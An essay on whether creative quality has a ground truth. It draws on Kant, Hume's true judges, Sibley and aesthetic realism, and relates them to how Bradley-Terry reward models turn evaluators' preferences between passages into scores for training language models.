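# Is There a Ground Truth for Creative Quality? Evaluator Preferences, Proxy Signals and Preference-Based Training

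## The question and the terms it uses

Creative quality is how good a story, poem, picture or piece of music is as a creative work. Editors, prize juries and ordinary readers often agree in their judgments of it, but nobody has a procedure that shows conclusively whether such a judgment is correct. Philosophers have long disputed whether anything makes these judgments correct or incorrect. The dispute began to matter in practice when developers started training language models on people's choices between pieces of text, because a developer who wants a model to write well has to decide what to train it towards. In machine learning, ground truth means the right answers against which researchers check a model's output. For creative quality, it would be whatever makes a judgment of quality correct, if anything does.

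### Four claims about two passages

Here are two invented versions of the same moment, one plain and one ornate.

> My mother kept my father's coat on the hook by the door for eleven years. In wet weather she moved it nearer the stove.

> For eleven winters my father's coat hung by the door like a dark bell no one would ring, and whenever the rain came combing down off the hills my mother carried it to the stove, as one carries a sleeping child in from the car.

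A reader who prefers the ornate passage could say "I like this more", "most readers like it more", "good judges would rate it higher" or, without mentioning any reader, "it is better". People switch between these claims without noticing, though they need different evidence. Her own report is almost conclusive evidence of what she likes, but finding out what most readers like requires counting, and she could be wrong about it. These first two claims are about evaluator preference, meaning what a particular person or model picks or rates higher under particular conditions. The claim about good judges is harder to test because it concerns what certain people would think if they read the passages carefully, and somebody has to decide who those people are.

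It seems that any of the four can be true while another is false. Gorodeisky (2019), in *On Liking Aesthetic Value*, accepts that a person can call a work good but not to her liking without contradicting herself. She compares this to judging that somebody merits respect without feeling any. What most people like can also differ from what is good. Nick Zangwill, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), writes that correctness about beauty is "not hostage to what most people like or judge". He contrasts beauty with food. If a man with a very unusual palate dislikes a dish that nearly everyone enjoys, he has made no mistake, and it makes no sense to suppose that the majority has made one. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, draws a similar contrast with colour, arguing that it would be much less surprising if many normal people in normal conditions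 were wrong about which things are beautiful than if they were wrong about which things are red.

These observations are about how people think and talk, so they are only limited evidence for a ground truth. A sceptic can accept that "it is better" means something different from "I like it more" and still hold that nothing in the world makes the first claim true.

### Do good judges approve a work because it is good?

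The claim about good judges and the claim that the ornate passage is better are the hardest to distinguish, because we would expect that if one is true, the other is too. Plato found the same difficulty with piety. In his dialogue *Euthyphro* (Project Gutenberg), Euthyphro tells Socrates that piety is what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so an act that some love and others hate would be both pious and impious. Euthyphro then defines piety as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the former. Socrates replies that if the gods love a thing because it is pious, their love cannot be what makes it pious, so Euthyphro has named only an attribute of piety and not its essence.

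The same argument applies to art, with good judges in place of the gods. Someone who starts from "good writing is writing that readers like" soon finds that readers disagree, and turns instead to what good judges agree in approving. Do the judges approve the work because it is good, or is it good because they approve it? Cooke (2003), in *Aesthetic Antirealism*, presents this as a choice between two readings of the judges' joint verdict. The verdict may be indicative of merit, as a thermometer reading is of temperature, or constitutive of merit, as winning an election makes someone mayor.

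Gorodeisky sides with Socrates. She argues that the musical *Hamilton* deserves our pleasure because it is brilliant, and that its power to please is not what makes it brilliant. The way critics argue gives her some support. A judge who favours the plain passage will cite the stove and what the narrator leaves out as her reasons, not her own approval. But it is hard to say what a paragraph's goodness could consist of if no possible reader could respond to it.

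Counting verdicts cannot settle whether approval indicates merit or constitutes it, because good judges approve good works on either reading. The readings differ on whether all the best judges could be wrong together. If approval only indicates merit, they could be, because merit would not depend on their approval. If approval constitutes merit, a single judge can still misjudge a poem when tired, but the whole body of properly qualified and attentive judges cannot.

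### Quality, popularity, correctness and creativity

Philosophers write more often about beauty or aesthetic value than about creative quality. Some use "aesthetic value" in nearly the same sense. Gorodeisky, following Berys Gaut, uses it to mean an object's value as a work of art, and she counts daring and insight towards it as well as grace. Creative quality is different from popularity, correctness and usefulness. Popularity is an evaluator preference summed over many people, and it changes with advertising and release dates even when the text doesn't. Correctness is different because a work can contain errors without losing much of its quality. Keats's sonnet on Chapman's Homer wrongly credits Cortez with discovering the Pacific, and few readers think much worse of the poem for it. Usefulness is different too, since the jingle that sells the most soap is not necessarily the best one.

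Creativity is easy to confuse with creative quality. The standard definition of creativity in psychology requires both originality and effectiveness (Kim and Runco, *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*). Originality alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of a meaningless string of letters, which may be new but is worthless, and cites Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". In place of "effective", psychologists have also used "useful", "worthwhile", "fit" or "appropriate to the task at hand". None of these terms specifies what makes a story effective, so the definition presupposes a standard of value without supplying one.

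The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes two kinds of novelty: being new to the maker and being new in history. In the first sense, Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it before him. A work can have little novelty in either sense and still be of high quality, as a superb late example of an old verse form might. Some philosophers think a work can also be creative without being good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims at once, which makes it useless even for torture, and they hold that it may still be creative. Gaut, by contrast, requires a creative thing to be good of its kind, though not necessarily good overall. "Good of its kind" is a helpful phrase for creative quality, which concerns how good a story is as a story.

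### A proof and a story

The sum of two even numbers is always even. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. If someone writes this proof in a formal language, a program can check each line against a fixed list of axioms and rules and accept or reject the whole. Two people who disagree about the proof can settle their disagreement by running the program. Socrates likewise remarks in the *Euthyphro* that arithmetic settles disputes about number and scales settle disputes about weight, while disputes about the good and the honourable leave people angry with one another.

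Nothing comparable exists for the two passages about the coat. A program can count their adjectives or check their spelling. In a longer story, it might detect that the coat hung for eleven years in one chapter and twelve in another. But no one knows how to combine such findings into an overall verdict. Fein, Russo and colleagues, who assembled pairs of Reddit stories for *LitBench* (2025), write that open-ended narratives "lack ground truths" and contrast them with mathematics and computer code.

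That phrase conflates the claim that people have no mechanical way to find out which story is better with the claim that neither story is better. The first does not imply the second. For example, there was an exact number of birds in the air over Asia at noon on a given day in 1400, though nobody has a procedure for finding it. Even in mathematics, where a program can verify that a proof is valid, mathematicians still argue over whether the proof is elegant or the theorem worth proving.

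### Training on preferences

Preference-based training adjusts a model so that it produces outputs that evaluators, or a model of them, prefer. Where a program can check the answers, developers can instead reward a model for getting them right. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) distinguishes that method from preference tuning, which he describes as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. Preference-based training usually starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and it has three steps.

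First, the developer collects comparisons in which an evaluator, either a person or another model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers favour comparisons partly because people find it easier to choose between two passages than to mark either one, and often do it more reliably. Next, the developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how much evaluators would like the response. Finally, the writer produces passages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the writer's internal settings to make high-scoring passages more likely. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this last step as including a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the writer directly from the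 pairs.

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two works, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the reward model gives the ornate passage 1.5 and the plain one 0.5. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that an evaluator picks the ornate passage is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. To fit the model to evaluators' choices, the developer computes a penalty for each comparison, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. With these scores, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator chose the ornate passage and 1.31 if she chose the plain one. The developer then adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons.

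Only the gap between scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73 per cent, so a score on its own has no meaning. A gap of 1 can separate two terrible passages or two excellent ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the fitting shows which response to a given prompt should score higher, but does not directly show whether either is good.

The formula also requires each work to have a single score, the same for every evaluator and every comparison. Real choices can break this assumption. If evaluators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores will fit, because r(A) would have to be larger than itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different features deciding different comparisons. For example, evaluators might judge one pair by rhythm and the next by plot. Evaluators also differ from one another. If half of them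 always choose the ornate passage and the other half always choose the plain one, the fitted gap between the two scores is zero, just as it would be if every evaluator had no preference and tossed a coin.

A good fit would not settle whether the scores measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers evaluators who read without full attention and fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats. Bradley–Terry scores can represent that liking perfectly, even though it differs from the evaluators' judgment on reflection and can reverse which of two texts they prefer. The score is a proxy, a measurable signal that developers use in place of what they want. Lambert speaks of "proxy reward models of the true objective". It is uncertain whether a true objective exists for a story.

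### Three families of answer

One family of answers holds that creative quality is a mind-independent fact, one that holds whatever any actual or hypothetical judge thinks or feels. The definition includes hypothetical judges because many philosophers accept that a work can be good even if nobody now admires it, but add that suitable people would admire it if they read it properly.

Those philosophers instead treat quality as a fact about qualified judges, the people whose traits make their verdicts count. David Hume's "true judges" are the best-known example. On this view quality is response-dependent, meaning that it consists in the responses certain judges have, or would have, under certain conditions. King's model case is colour, on the view that an apple is red because people see it as red in normal conditions. The labels "realism" and "antirealism" don't reliably separate these positions,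 since Cooke classes the response-dependent view as a modest realism and calls his own view antirealism, yet he too holds that the best judgments constitute truth about art.

The remaining theorists deny that there is any shared fact about quality. Some think "it is better" only reports or expresses the speaker's own liking. Others think it is true only relative to a standard that another reader may not share, and a few think all such claims are false.

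One reader argues that the plain passage is better, and another argues that the ornate one is. If quality is independent of all judges, at least one reader is mistaken, and could be mistaken even if every critic agreed with her. If quality is a fact about qualified judges, a reader is mistaken when those judges would favour the other passage, but if they would divide evenly, there may be nothing to be mistaken about. If there is no shared fact about quality, the two readers may contradict each other without either being mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, and they dispute whether it is coherent.

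## Quality as a fact independent of every judge

On the most demanding view of creative quality, one of the two passages about the coat could be better even if every reader, however well qualified, would prefer the other. Philosophers call this view aesthetic realism, though some also use the name for weaker views. Evers, in *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, quotes Elizabeth Tropman's definition of the independence this view requires. She calls a fact about a work response-independent if it holds independently of the particular responses that "any actual or hypothetical agent" has towards the work. The responses she means are beliefs and judgments about the work's aesthetic features, attitudes towards it such as approval or dislike, and feelings such as pleasure or pain.

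Hanson (2018), in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, sets out the realist thesis that statements about beauty aim to state facts and that some such facts exist. These facts do not depend on the attitudes people have, the attitudes they would have in ideal conditions, or the attitudes ideal observers would have. In her example, Venice would be beautiful even if nobody admired it and even if ideal observers would not. Such observers can at best detect beauty, not determine it. Hanson adds that the realist must describe them in non-aesthetic terms, because if "ideal observer" meant "someone who never misses or mistakes beauty", nothing could be beautiful without their seeing it, on any theory.

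Hanson writes about beauty, which many philosophers distinguish from artistic merit because a painting can have either without the other. Creative quality is closer to artistic merit, and some arguments for realism work better for merit than for beauty.

A realist can still allow quality to depend on minds in some ways. Tropman limits her definition to attitudes and feelings so that a painting's beauty may depend on its colours, even if colour itself depends on how people see. Hanson draws a comparison with morality. A sharp remark may be wrong because it hurt somebody's feelings, yet a moral realist denies that anyone's disapproval is what makes it wrong. Similarly, a realist might say that a comedy is good partly because it makes people laugh, provided that nobody's approval is what makes the laughter count in its favour. Read strictly, Tropman's wording excludes this view, because amusement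 is a feeling about the work. Hanson requires only the relevant kind of independence, which seems more sensible for fiction because so much of a writer's effort goes into affecting readers.

### Kant on wine and beauty

Modern arguments about realism usually begin with Immanuel Kant's 1790 account of the judgment of taste. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zangwill describes its two essential features. A person who judges a poem beautiful bases the judgment on the pleasure she feels, not on measurement or proof, and she thinks everyone else should agree. Someone who enjoys Canary wine does not require others to enjoy it, but someone who calls a thing beautiful speaks of beauty "as if it were a property of things" and rebukes people who disagree.

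Kant knew that people generalise about food too, as when they say that lamb tastes better with garlic, and a good cook knows more about such things than a bad one. But the cook knows what will please a certain kind of palate, so the claim about lamb holds for most people and doesn't require the rest to agree. Zangwill, who holds that a majority can be wrong about beauty, extends this contrast between food and beauty from verdicts to the feelings behind them. Zangwill thinks that getting no pleasure from Shakespeare's sonnets is itself an error, whereas neither person is wrong if one enjoys Canary wine and the other doesn't.

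The two marks are hard to combine because pleasures vary from person to person, yet a judgment resting on pleasure is supposed to be correct or incorrect for everyone. Zangwill calls this problem the Big Question in aesthetics. A realist can answer that the pleasure represents a quality the work has, much as sight represents a shape. Kant instead traced the pleasure to a harmony between imagination and understanding, faculties he thought all people share, and so explained the claim on everyone's assent without appealing to a property of the object. Someone can therefore accept Kant's description of what people claim when they call something beautiful without being a realist, since those people could all be claiming too much.

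### The argument from how people judge

The main argument for realism starts from the fact that people treat some verdicts about quality as mistakes. Evers quotes Malcolm Budd, who says it would be absurd to deny that Bach's *Art of Fugue* is finer than a few notes Budd has just thrown together and titled *Better Than the Art of Fugue*. Zangwill adds that people who say all taste is equal still judge music and household objects as though it weren't. Most lay people deny that such judgments are objective when surveys ask them directly, but Zangwill thinks their behavior is better evidence than their stated views.

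People also revise their own verdicts and regard the change as a correction. A reader who found the plain passage dull at twenty might notice at forty what it means to move a dead man's coat nearer the stove. She would probably say she had missed something, which people don't say when they come to like olives. Evers (2019), in *Aesthetic properties, mind-independence, and companions in guilt*, observes that when friends admire a work you think is bad, their admiration may make you doubt yourself, but you then look for a feature of the work that you overlooked.

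A further premise is that people defer to experts. Evers finds no consistent habit of deferring about beauty, because ordinary people do not withdraw their judgments when they learn what experts think. He finds deference more plausible for artistic merit, at least among non-experts, and merit is also less closely connected with enjoyment. He cites Noël Carroll, who stays up all night reading horror novels but thinks none of the hundred or so he has recently read was any good, and who ranks William Golding's *Rites of Passage* far above the Stephen King books he buys obsessively.

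Finally, people who disagree about a work give each other reasons by pointing to the work. The realist concludes that the best explanation of all this behaviour is a fact about quality that verdicts can get right or wrong and that does not consist in anyone's response. In *Aesthetic non-naturalism*, Evers adds evidence from language: people say that the Alhambra is beautiful, without adding "for Sara", and they say that they know it. He thinks that philosophers who accept these observations should treat realism as the default view and give it up only if they face serious objections.

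The premises are a problem for anyone who thinks "it is better" means only "I like it", but the final step is much weaker. Even if quality consisted in what qualified judges would approve, individuals and whole majorities could still be mistaken, change their minds for good reasons and defer to people who know more. Evers himself notes that Budd argues only for independence from individuals, and the Bach example establishes nothing stronger. Evers replies that if merit consisted in judges' reactions, those reactions would be direct evidence of merit, whereas critics look for that evidence in the work. But someone who thinks merit does consist in those reactions can answer that critics examine the work because its features produce them.

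People call a dish delicious without adding "for me", and they argue about restaurants. Don Loeb has pointed out that the observations that are supposed to make realism the default view of morality would also make it the default view of food. Many readers will take this as a reason to distrust this kind of argument. Evers accepts the parallel and suggests that realism about food has more in its favour than people suppose. That reply is hard to accept for anyone who started from Kant, because his example of wine was meant to be the clear case in which there is nothing to be right about.

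### Disagreement among informed people

If quality were a fact, we might expect people who know a great deal about books or films to agree on it. Often they disagree, and about more than how to rank two acknowledged masters. Evers mentions the film *Boyhood*, which some critics praise and others consider a failure, and the artist Damien Hirst, whom some rate highly and others call a charlatan. Disagreement between judges in the best possible position to know is a central part of Cooke's case against realism. If two such judges have missed nothing and still disagree, it is hard to say what the mistaken one got wrong.

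Tropman replies that seeing a work's beauty can take patience, a clear head, repeated exposure and a certain sensibility. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore attributes most differences of opinion to people attending to different qualities of the same object. When critics deny that an admired object is beautiful, he thinks, it usually does have the quality its admirers see, but the critics are attending only to an ugly quality it also has or a beautiful one it lacks. One reader of the ornate passage may be thinking of the sleeping child and another of the "dark bell", and each could be right about the part she has in mind.

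Moore's explanation has the merit of being testable. If he is right, a dispute should shrink once each reader has shown the other what she noticed. Some disputes do shrink this way, for example in reading groups. For the rest, the realist can say that one party lacks the sensibility to see what is there. Evers objects that this explains nothing if "sensibility" just means the ability to detect beauty. He adds that patience and exposure can hardly explain why people disagree about a single colour or a vase. He suggests that people's own enjoyment misleads them, because pleasure in a thing can feel objectively appropriate when the quality is absent and can fail to arise when it is present. This is possible, but it gives the realist a problem, since pleasure was also supposed to be the main evidence for the quality.

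A related worry is that people who apply "beautiful" to very different things may not be discussing one property, just as someone who regularly called cola "water" would probably mean something different by the word. Evers adapts a reply from Billy Dunaway's work on moral words. On this view, what "beautiful" refers to depends on the whole pattern of its use, including general beliefs people share, such as that beauty is valuable and gives us a reason to pay attention. A single property could fit that pattern best even if many people apply the word to the wrong things.

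Disagreement does not refute realism, because people can be wrong about any kind of fact. But for each dispute that persists after discussion, the realist has to explain who went wrong and how.

### A world nobody sees

Many philosophers find it odd to suppose that a thing could have aesthetic value to which nobody could respond. Marcia Eaton, whom Hanson quotes, says that the very meaning of aesthetic terms "carries a subjective element". Hanson answers that a realist can agree that beauty usually pleases people and deny only that beauty consists in pleasing them. She finds a conspicuous absence of arguments that it does. She also thinks that "It's beautiful but I don't like it" doesn't sound contradictory in the way that "It's true but I don't believe it" does. Evers disagrees with her about beauty, but he allows that one can judge a work good without finding it beautiful, so the oddness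 of calling something beautiful without liking it may not extend to judgments of merit.

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore answers Henry Sidgwick, who had written that no one would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings. Moore asks us to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One is exceedingly beautiful, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, in exquisite proportion, and the other is the ugliest world possible, a single heap of filth. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to bring it about if we could do nothing more valuable. Later in the book he concedes that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of someone's being conscious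 of it.

Moore's example combines two questions that a realist about quality needs to separate, whether the unseen world is beautiful and whether its beauty is worth having. A person could say yes to one and no to the other. The example also fails to distinguish realism from its nearest rival, the view that beauty consists in what suitable observers would feel. Moore tells us to fill the world with the things we most admire, so we would admire it if we could see it, and someone who holds the rival view can agree that it is beautiful. Sidgwick had already remarked that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that some standard of beauty is valid for all minds. To support realism, Moore would have needed a world that is beautiful even though the best imaginable observers would find it dull, and few people have a firm opinion about such a world.

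Suppose one copy of a novel survives after the last person who could read its language dies, and nobody will ever decipher it. It would be strange to say the novel got worse when she died, since its sentences and plot did not change. Its quality does not seem to depend on having readers. But the example is compatible with the view that quality depends on how readers would respond, since a person who knew the language would still admire the book.

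Unlike Moore's mountains, a novel needs minds for more than admiration, because marks on a page tell no story without a language. A realist can treat meaning as Tropman treats colour, as something the quality depends on but that is not itself a response to the quality. A harder case for the realist is a novel in which no possible reader, whatever their intelligence or temperament, could find anything to admire. Realism implies that such a novel might be superb, and it is hard to know what that would mean.

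### How anyone could detect it

If quality does not consist in anyone's response, the realist has to explain how people find out about it. This is hardest for the version of realism that Evers thinks most promising. He argues that facts about beauty would be non-natural, meaning that they are unlike anything the empirical sciences study and have no causal role. One of his reasons is that proofs and theories can be beautiful, although they are abstract and cause nothing. Another is that a thing's beauty depends on how it looks or sounds, which probably depends on how observers are made, and it is hard to think of a natural property that depends on appearances in this way but is still independent of minds. But if beauty causes nothing, it does not cause people's beliefs about it, and Evers says in the 2019 paper that it is unclear how one could perceive such a property.

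His later paper suggests a reply that divides the judgment into parts. We need our eyes to learn how a painting looks, and the ordinary causal explanation applies to that part. Judging that appearance to be beautiful is not a further observation, so it requires no further signal from the canvas. Hanson helps make this less mysterious by comparing it to recognising a face, an example she takes from Robert Audi. People recognise Karl by his brows and nose without reasoning from premises about them, and they may have no beliefs about those features at all. In the same way, an object's features could enable a person to see that it is beautiful without inferring its beauty from them.

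The comparison shows how a judgment can be immediate and still depend on features, but not that judgments of beauty are reliable. When we think we recognise Karl, we can ask him his name, and we learned to recognise faces partly through such corrections. We can check a verdict about beauty only against other verdicts. If beauty has no effects, any match between it and our verdicts would seem to be luck.

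Realists often respond that the same objections apply to other kinds of facts. Informed people disagree about morality, and moral facts have no obvious causal role either, yet many philosophers believe in them. Hanson examines five supposed differences between morality and beauty and argues that none makes realism less plausible for beauty than for morality. One is that we can judge an action from a description but have to see Venice ourselves to judge its beauty. She answers that a description leaves out how Venice looks, just as a photograph leaves out what a person intended, so each kind of judgment needs the right kind of information.

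Philosophers make a similar argument about reasons for belief. If someone says the evidence counts against aesthetic facts, and that we therefore ought not to believe in them, she is relying on a fact about what we ought to believe. No instrument detects that fact, and it applies to people whatever they want. So she cannot consistently reject aesthetic facts merely because they share those two features.

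These comparisons answer the blanket objection that no fact could be of this kind. They don't show that any aesthetic fact exists, and Hanson points out that someone who sees no difference between ethics and aesthetics could equally well give up moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore himself conceded in 1942 that the view of moral judgments as expressions of feeling had as good a claim to be true as his own, though he soon changed his mind back. Facts about evidence are harder to give up, but they are also less like facts about quality. People who disagree about what some evidence supports can often make a prediction and see whether it comes true, but the two readers of the coat passages have no prediction to check. In 2019 Evers doubted realism about beauty and found it more promising for artistic merit. The later *Aesthetic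 non-naturalism* defends it as a serious option for beauty too, but sets aside the general question of how anyone could know such facts.

### Sibley on features and qualities

Realists and their opponents mostly agree that a work's quality depends on what is in it. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) observed that anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters or deals with life in a manufacturing town, but that it takes some perceptiveness to tell that its characters never come to life, or that a poem is tightly knit. He called terms that take such perceptiveness to apply aesthetic. He held that aesthetic qualities ultimately depend on non-aesthetic features, so that a vase is delicate because of its particular curve and pale colours, but that no list of such features, however long, guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

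Sibley claims that no list of features such as colour and line can guarantee that a work is delicate, which is a stronger claim than that "delicate" lacks a strict definition. "Square" has a definition, four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has none, but being good at chess can count only in favour of intelligence, and a person with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. "Contract" applies for certain when there is an offer and an acceptance and nothing, such as fraud or duress, defeats it. Pale colours and slim lines are typical of delicate things, but they are also typical of insipid ones, and a painting with every typical feature of delicacy may turn out to be merely anaemic. Some features do not even typically count for or against a quality. Sibley says that regular metre and rhyme make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

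A quality can depend entirely on certain features even though no list of them guarantees it, because it depends on the whole particular arrangement. Hanson quotes a later article in which Sibley says that changing one word in a poem may transform its aesthetic character. All the words together fix that character (leaving aside whether it matters who wrote them), but a description that complete fits only the one poem and gives no rule for judging others. The complete description of a text is the text itself, and the way to find out whether it is moving is to read it. Moore had reached a similar conclusion in *The Ideal*, where he denies that there can be a single criterion of beauty and says that what distinguishes a beautiful object from all others is as essential to its beauty as what it shares with them.

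None of this counts against realism. As Hanson notes, many philosophers who think that morality has no general principles are realists about morality.

### What this means for a checklist of good style

Suppose an editor admires the plain passage about the coat and lists its features: two short declarative sentences, a single household object, a specific number of years, no simile, and a small physical action at the end. Here is an invented passage that has all of them.

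> My brother kept my uncle's ladder in the shed by the gate for eleven years. In dry weather he moved it nearer the fence.

Almost nobody would think this is as good. The editor might add that the object should suggest an absent person, but the ornate passage meets that condition too, as would a lot of sentimental writing. She might add that the suggestion should be restrained, or that the detail should be telling. These additions help, but "restrained" and "telling" are aesthetic terms in Sibley's sense, and applying them takes the judgment that the list was meant to replace. So a checklist can keep out bad work only if a good reader applies it.

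Checklists still have uses. Sibley accepts that features can rule a quality out, since a painting that consists only of a few very pale bars cannot be garish. He also accepts that features can be good evidence for a quality. He imagines a man with no sensitivity to qualities such as delicacy who watches carefully, works out some rules and is often right. A slight change in the object could make his rules fail at any time, and even when he is right, he has guessed that the thing is delicate rather than seen it. Sibley's argument leaves open the empirical question of how often the man would be right about new works.

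A checklist for overall quality also has to get from aesthetic qualities to a verdict, a step Sibley deliberately left out. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* starts from his thesis and argues that this step is impossible, because aesthetic qualities are incommensurable even in very similar works, which leaves no rational basis for comparing them. That seems too sweeping. Budd can rank Bach's music above the scrambled notes without weighing qualities against each other, because the music has admirable qualities and the notes have none. The passages about the coat are a harder case, because the plain one has restraint and the ornate one has a memorable image. An editor could rank them by awarding three points for restraint and two for imagery, but she would have to justify the extra point for restraint.

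## Quality as what qualified judges would approve

If scoring features such as restraint and imagery can't settle whether a piece is good, an editor might ask whose judgment to trust. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) gives the best-known answer. Hume denied that beauty is a quality in objects, but he also thought that some people judge books badly, and he looked for the standard in how the best-qualified readers respond.

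### From feelings to a standard

Hume begins by observing that everyone applauds elegance, simplicity and spirit in writing and condemns affectation and coldness, because praise or blame is part of what those words mean. When critics turn to particular works, they disagree and discover that they meant different things by the words. Hume thinks the reverse usually happens in science, where people quarrel over general statements until they explain their terms and find that they agreed all along. Two readers of the coat passages could agree that good prose is never affected but disagree about whether the ornate passage is affected. Agreement on criteria is therefore weak evidence that people will agree about works, which is a problem for anyone who writes a rubric to train a model.

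Hume then sets out the argument that all tastes are equal. Of a thousand opinions about one subject, only one can be true, because opinions refer to something outside themselves. Feelings don't, so a thousand different feelings about the same poem are all "right", and each reader should be content with her own. Hume accepts much of this, including the claim that beauty belongs to feeling, but he points out that people believe in the equality of tastes only when the works are nearly equal. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

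Hume uses colour to explain how one feeling can be better than another when neither represents anything. A man with a fever does not claim that his palate can judge flavours, and a man with jaundice does not claim to judge colours. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true colour, even if colour is "merely a phantasm of the senses". Similarly, if people with sound faculties largely agree in what they feel about a poem, their agreement gives us an idea of its true beauty. Hume therefore needs to say what in criticism corresponds to a healthy eye and to daylight.

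### The true judge

Hume thinks that sound taste, unlike healthy eyesight, is very rare. He lists five traits that a true judge needs: delicacy, practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. The company laughs at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Delicacy is the ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture, even in small amounts. Hume thinks general rules of art provide the same kind of proof in criticism as the key did for the wine. To convince a bad critic, we state a principle, show him examples in which he feels its effect, and then show that it also applies to the work he misjudged. The critic then has to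 conclude that the fault is his own. Hume adds that the kinsmen would have had the better palates even if nobody had emptied the barrel, although it would have been harder to prove.

The key shows that the kinsmen tasted something real, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. A drinker could agree that the iron was there and still enjoy the wine. Pavel Zahrádka, writing in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics (2014), adds that sharper senses do not guarantee better taste. A decorator may distinguish more shades than other people without having better taste in rooms, and someone unusually sensitive to colour may see separate tints in a Barnett Newman canvas where others see a single field. Hume's way of convincing the bad critic also needs principles that carry over from one work to the next, and Sibley's example of regular metre suggests that they do so unreliably.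 Hume himself treats the rules as generalisations about what has pleased people, and says that if readers enjoy what critics call faults, those features are not faults.

Each of the other traits corrects a different failing. Without practice in an art, a judge's feelings are confused and he can say little more than that a work is beautiful or ugly. Without comparison, he assumes that the best work he knows is the best possible. Hume says that even the crudest painting has some bright colour, and that only people who know better paintings will find it poor. A judge free from prejudice sets aside any friendship or quarrel with the author and takes the position of the work's intended audience. A modern reader of an ancient speech, for example, keeps in mind whom the orator was trying to win over. Good sense allows a judge to consider a work as a whole, see how its parts fit together and ask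 whether it achieves its purpose.

A calm mind, full attention and more than one reading are the equivalent of daylight. Hume says that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading of any piece and confounds the genuine feeling of beauty, because the reader has not yet seen how the parts are related. He also describes a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first and "soon palls upon the taste". If he is right, a first reading is biased towards writing that makes its effect at once. The ornate passage about the coat might lose some of its admirers by the third reading, or it might keep them, but asking each reader to choose after a single quick look will not show which.

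Hume concludes that the "joint verdict" of judges with all five traits is the true standard of taste and beauty. He admits that the question of where to find such people is embarrassing, but replies that it is a question of fact, and that we can argue from evidence about whether a critic is practised or prejudiced, as we do in other disputes. Scholars disagree about whether he meant people who could exist. Kwok (2014), in *Reading Hume's 'Of the standard of taste'*, argues that true judges are ideal. We observe that practice and comparison improve judgment, and we imagine that improvement continuing until it is complete. Stephanie Ross, whom Kwok is answering, thinks that true judges must be real, because a person can always practise more, so nobody could complete the process. If Kwok is right, any actual panel of judges only approximates the standard.

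### Stating the view exactly

Philosophers often put views of this kind as a biconditional, a claim that one thing holds if and only if another does:

> A work is good if and only if judges with traits T, in conditions C, would approve it.

Here T stands for Hume's five traits and C for calm, attentive and repeated reading from the position the work requires. For comparisons, one work is better than another if and only if such judges would prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* lists several philosophers who read Hume in roughly this way, but gives reasons to think they are mistaken, including that he denied verdicts of taste are true or false. The biconditional is probably best regarded as a modern view based on his ideas.

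A realist could also accept that a work is good if and only if qualified judges would approve of it. This biconditional leaves open the Euthyphro question of whether judges approve of a work because it is good or it is good because they approve. It becomes a rival to realism only with the addition that the judges' approval makes the work good. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) attributes an intermediate position to the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, who holds that a work's value consists in its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. He prefers to treat the critics' preferences as tracking that value. On his view, quality still depends on critics' responses, but on their experiences rather than the verdicts that follow.

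The biconditional concerns what judges would approve, so a good work need not have any admirers. Approval does not guarantee quality either, because a rater may lack T or have read in a hurry. Ratings are therefore evidence about quality but do not constitute it.

For this reason, a majority of actual raters can be wrong. Suppose 100 people compare the coat passages and 70 choose the ornate one. Only ten of the 100 have the traits and have read carefully, and eight of those ten choose the plain one. Their votes are evidence that the plain passage is better, but not proof, because the biconditional concerns what such judges would prefer in general, including those nobody asked.

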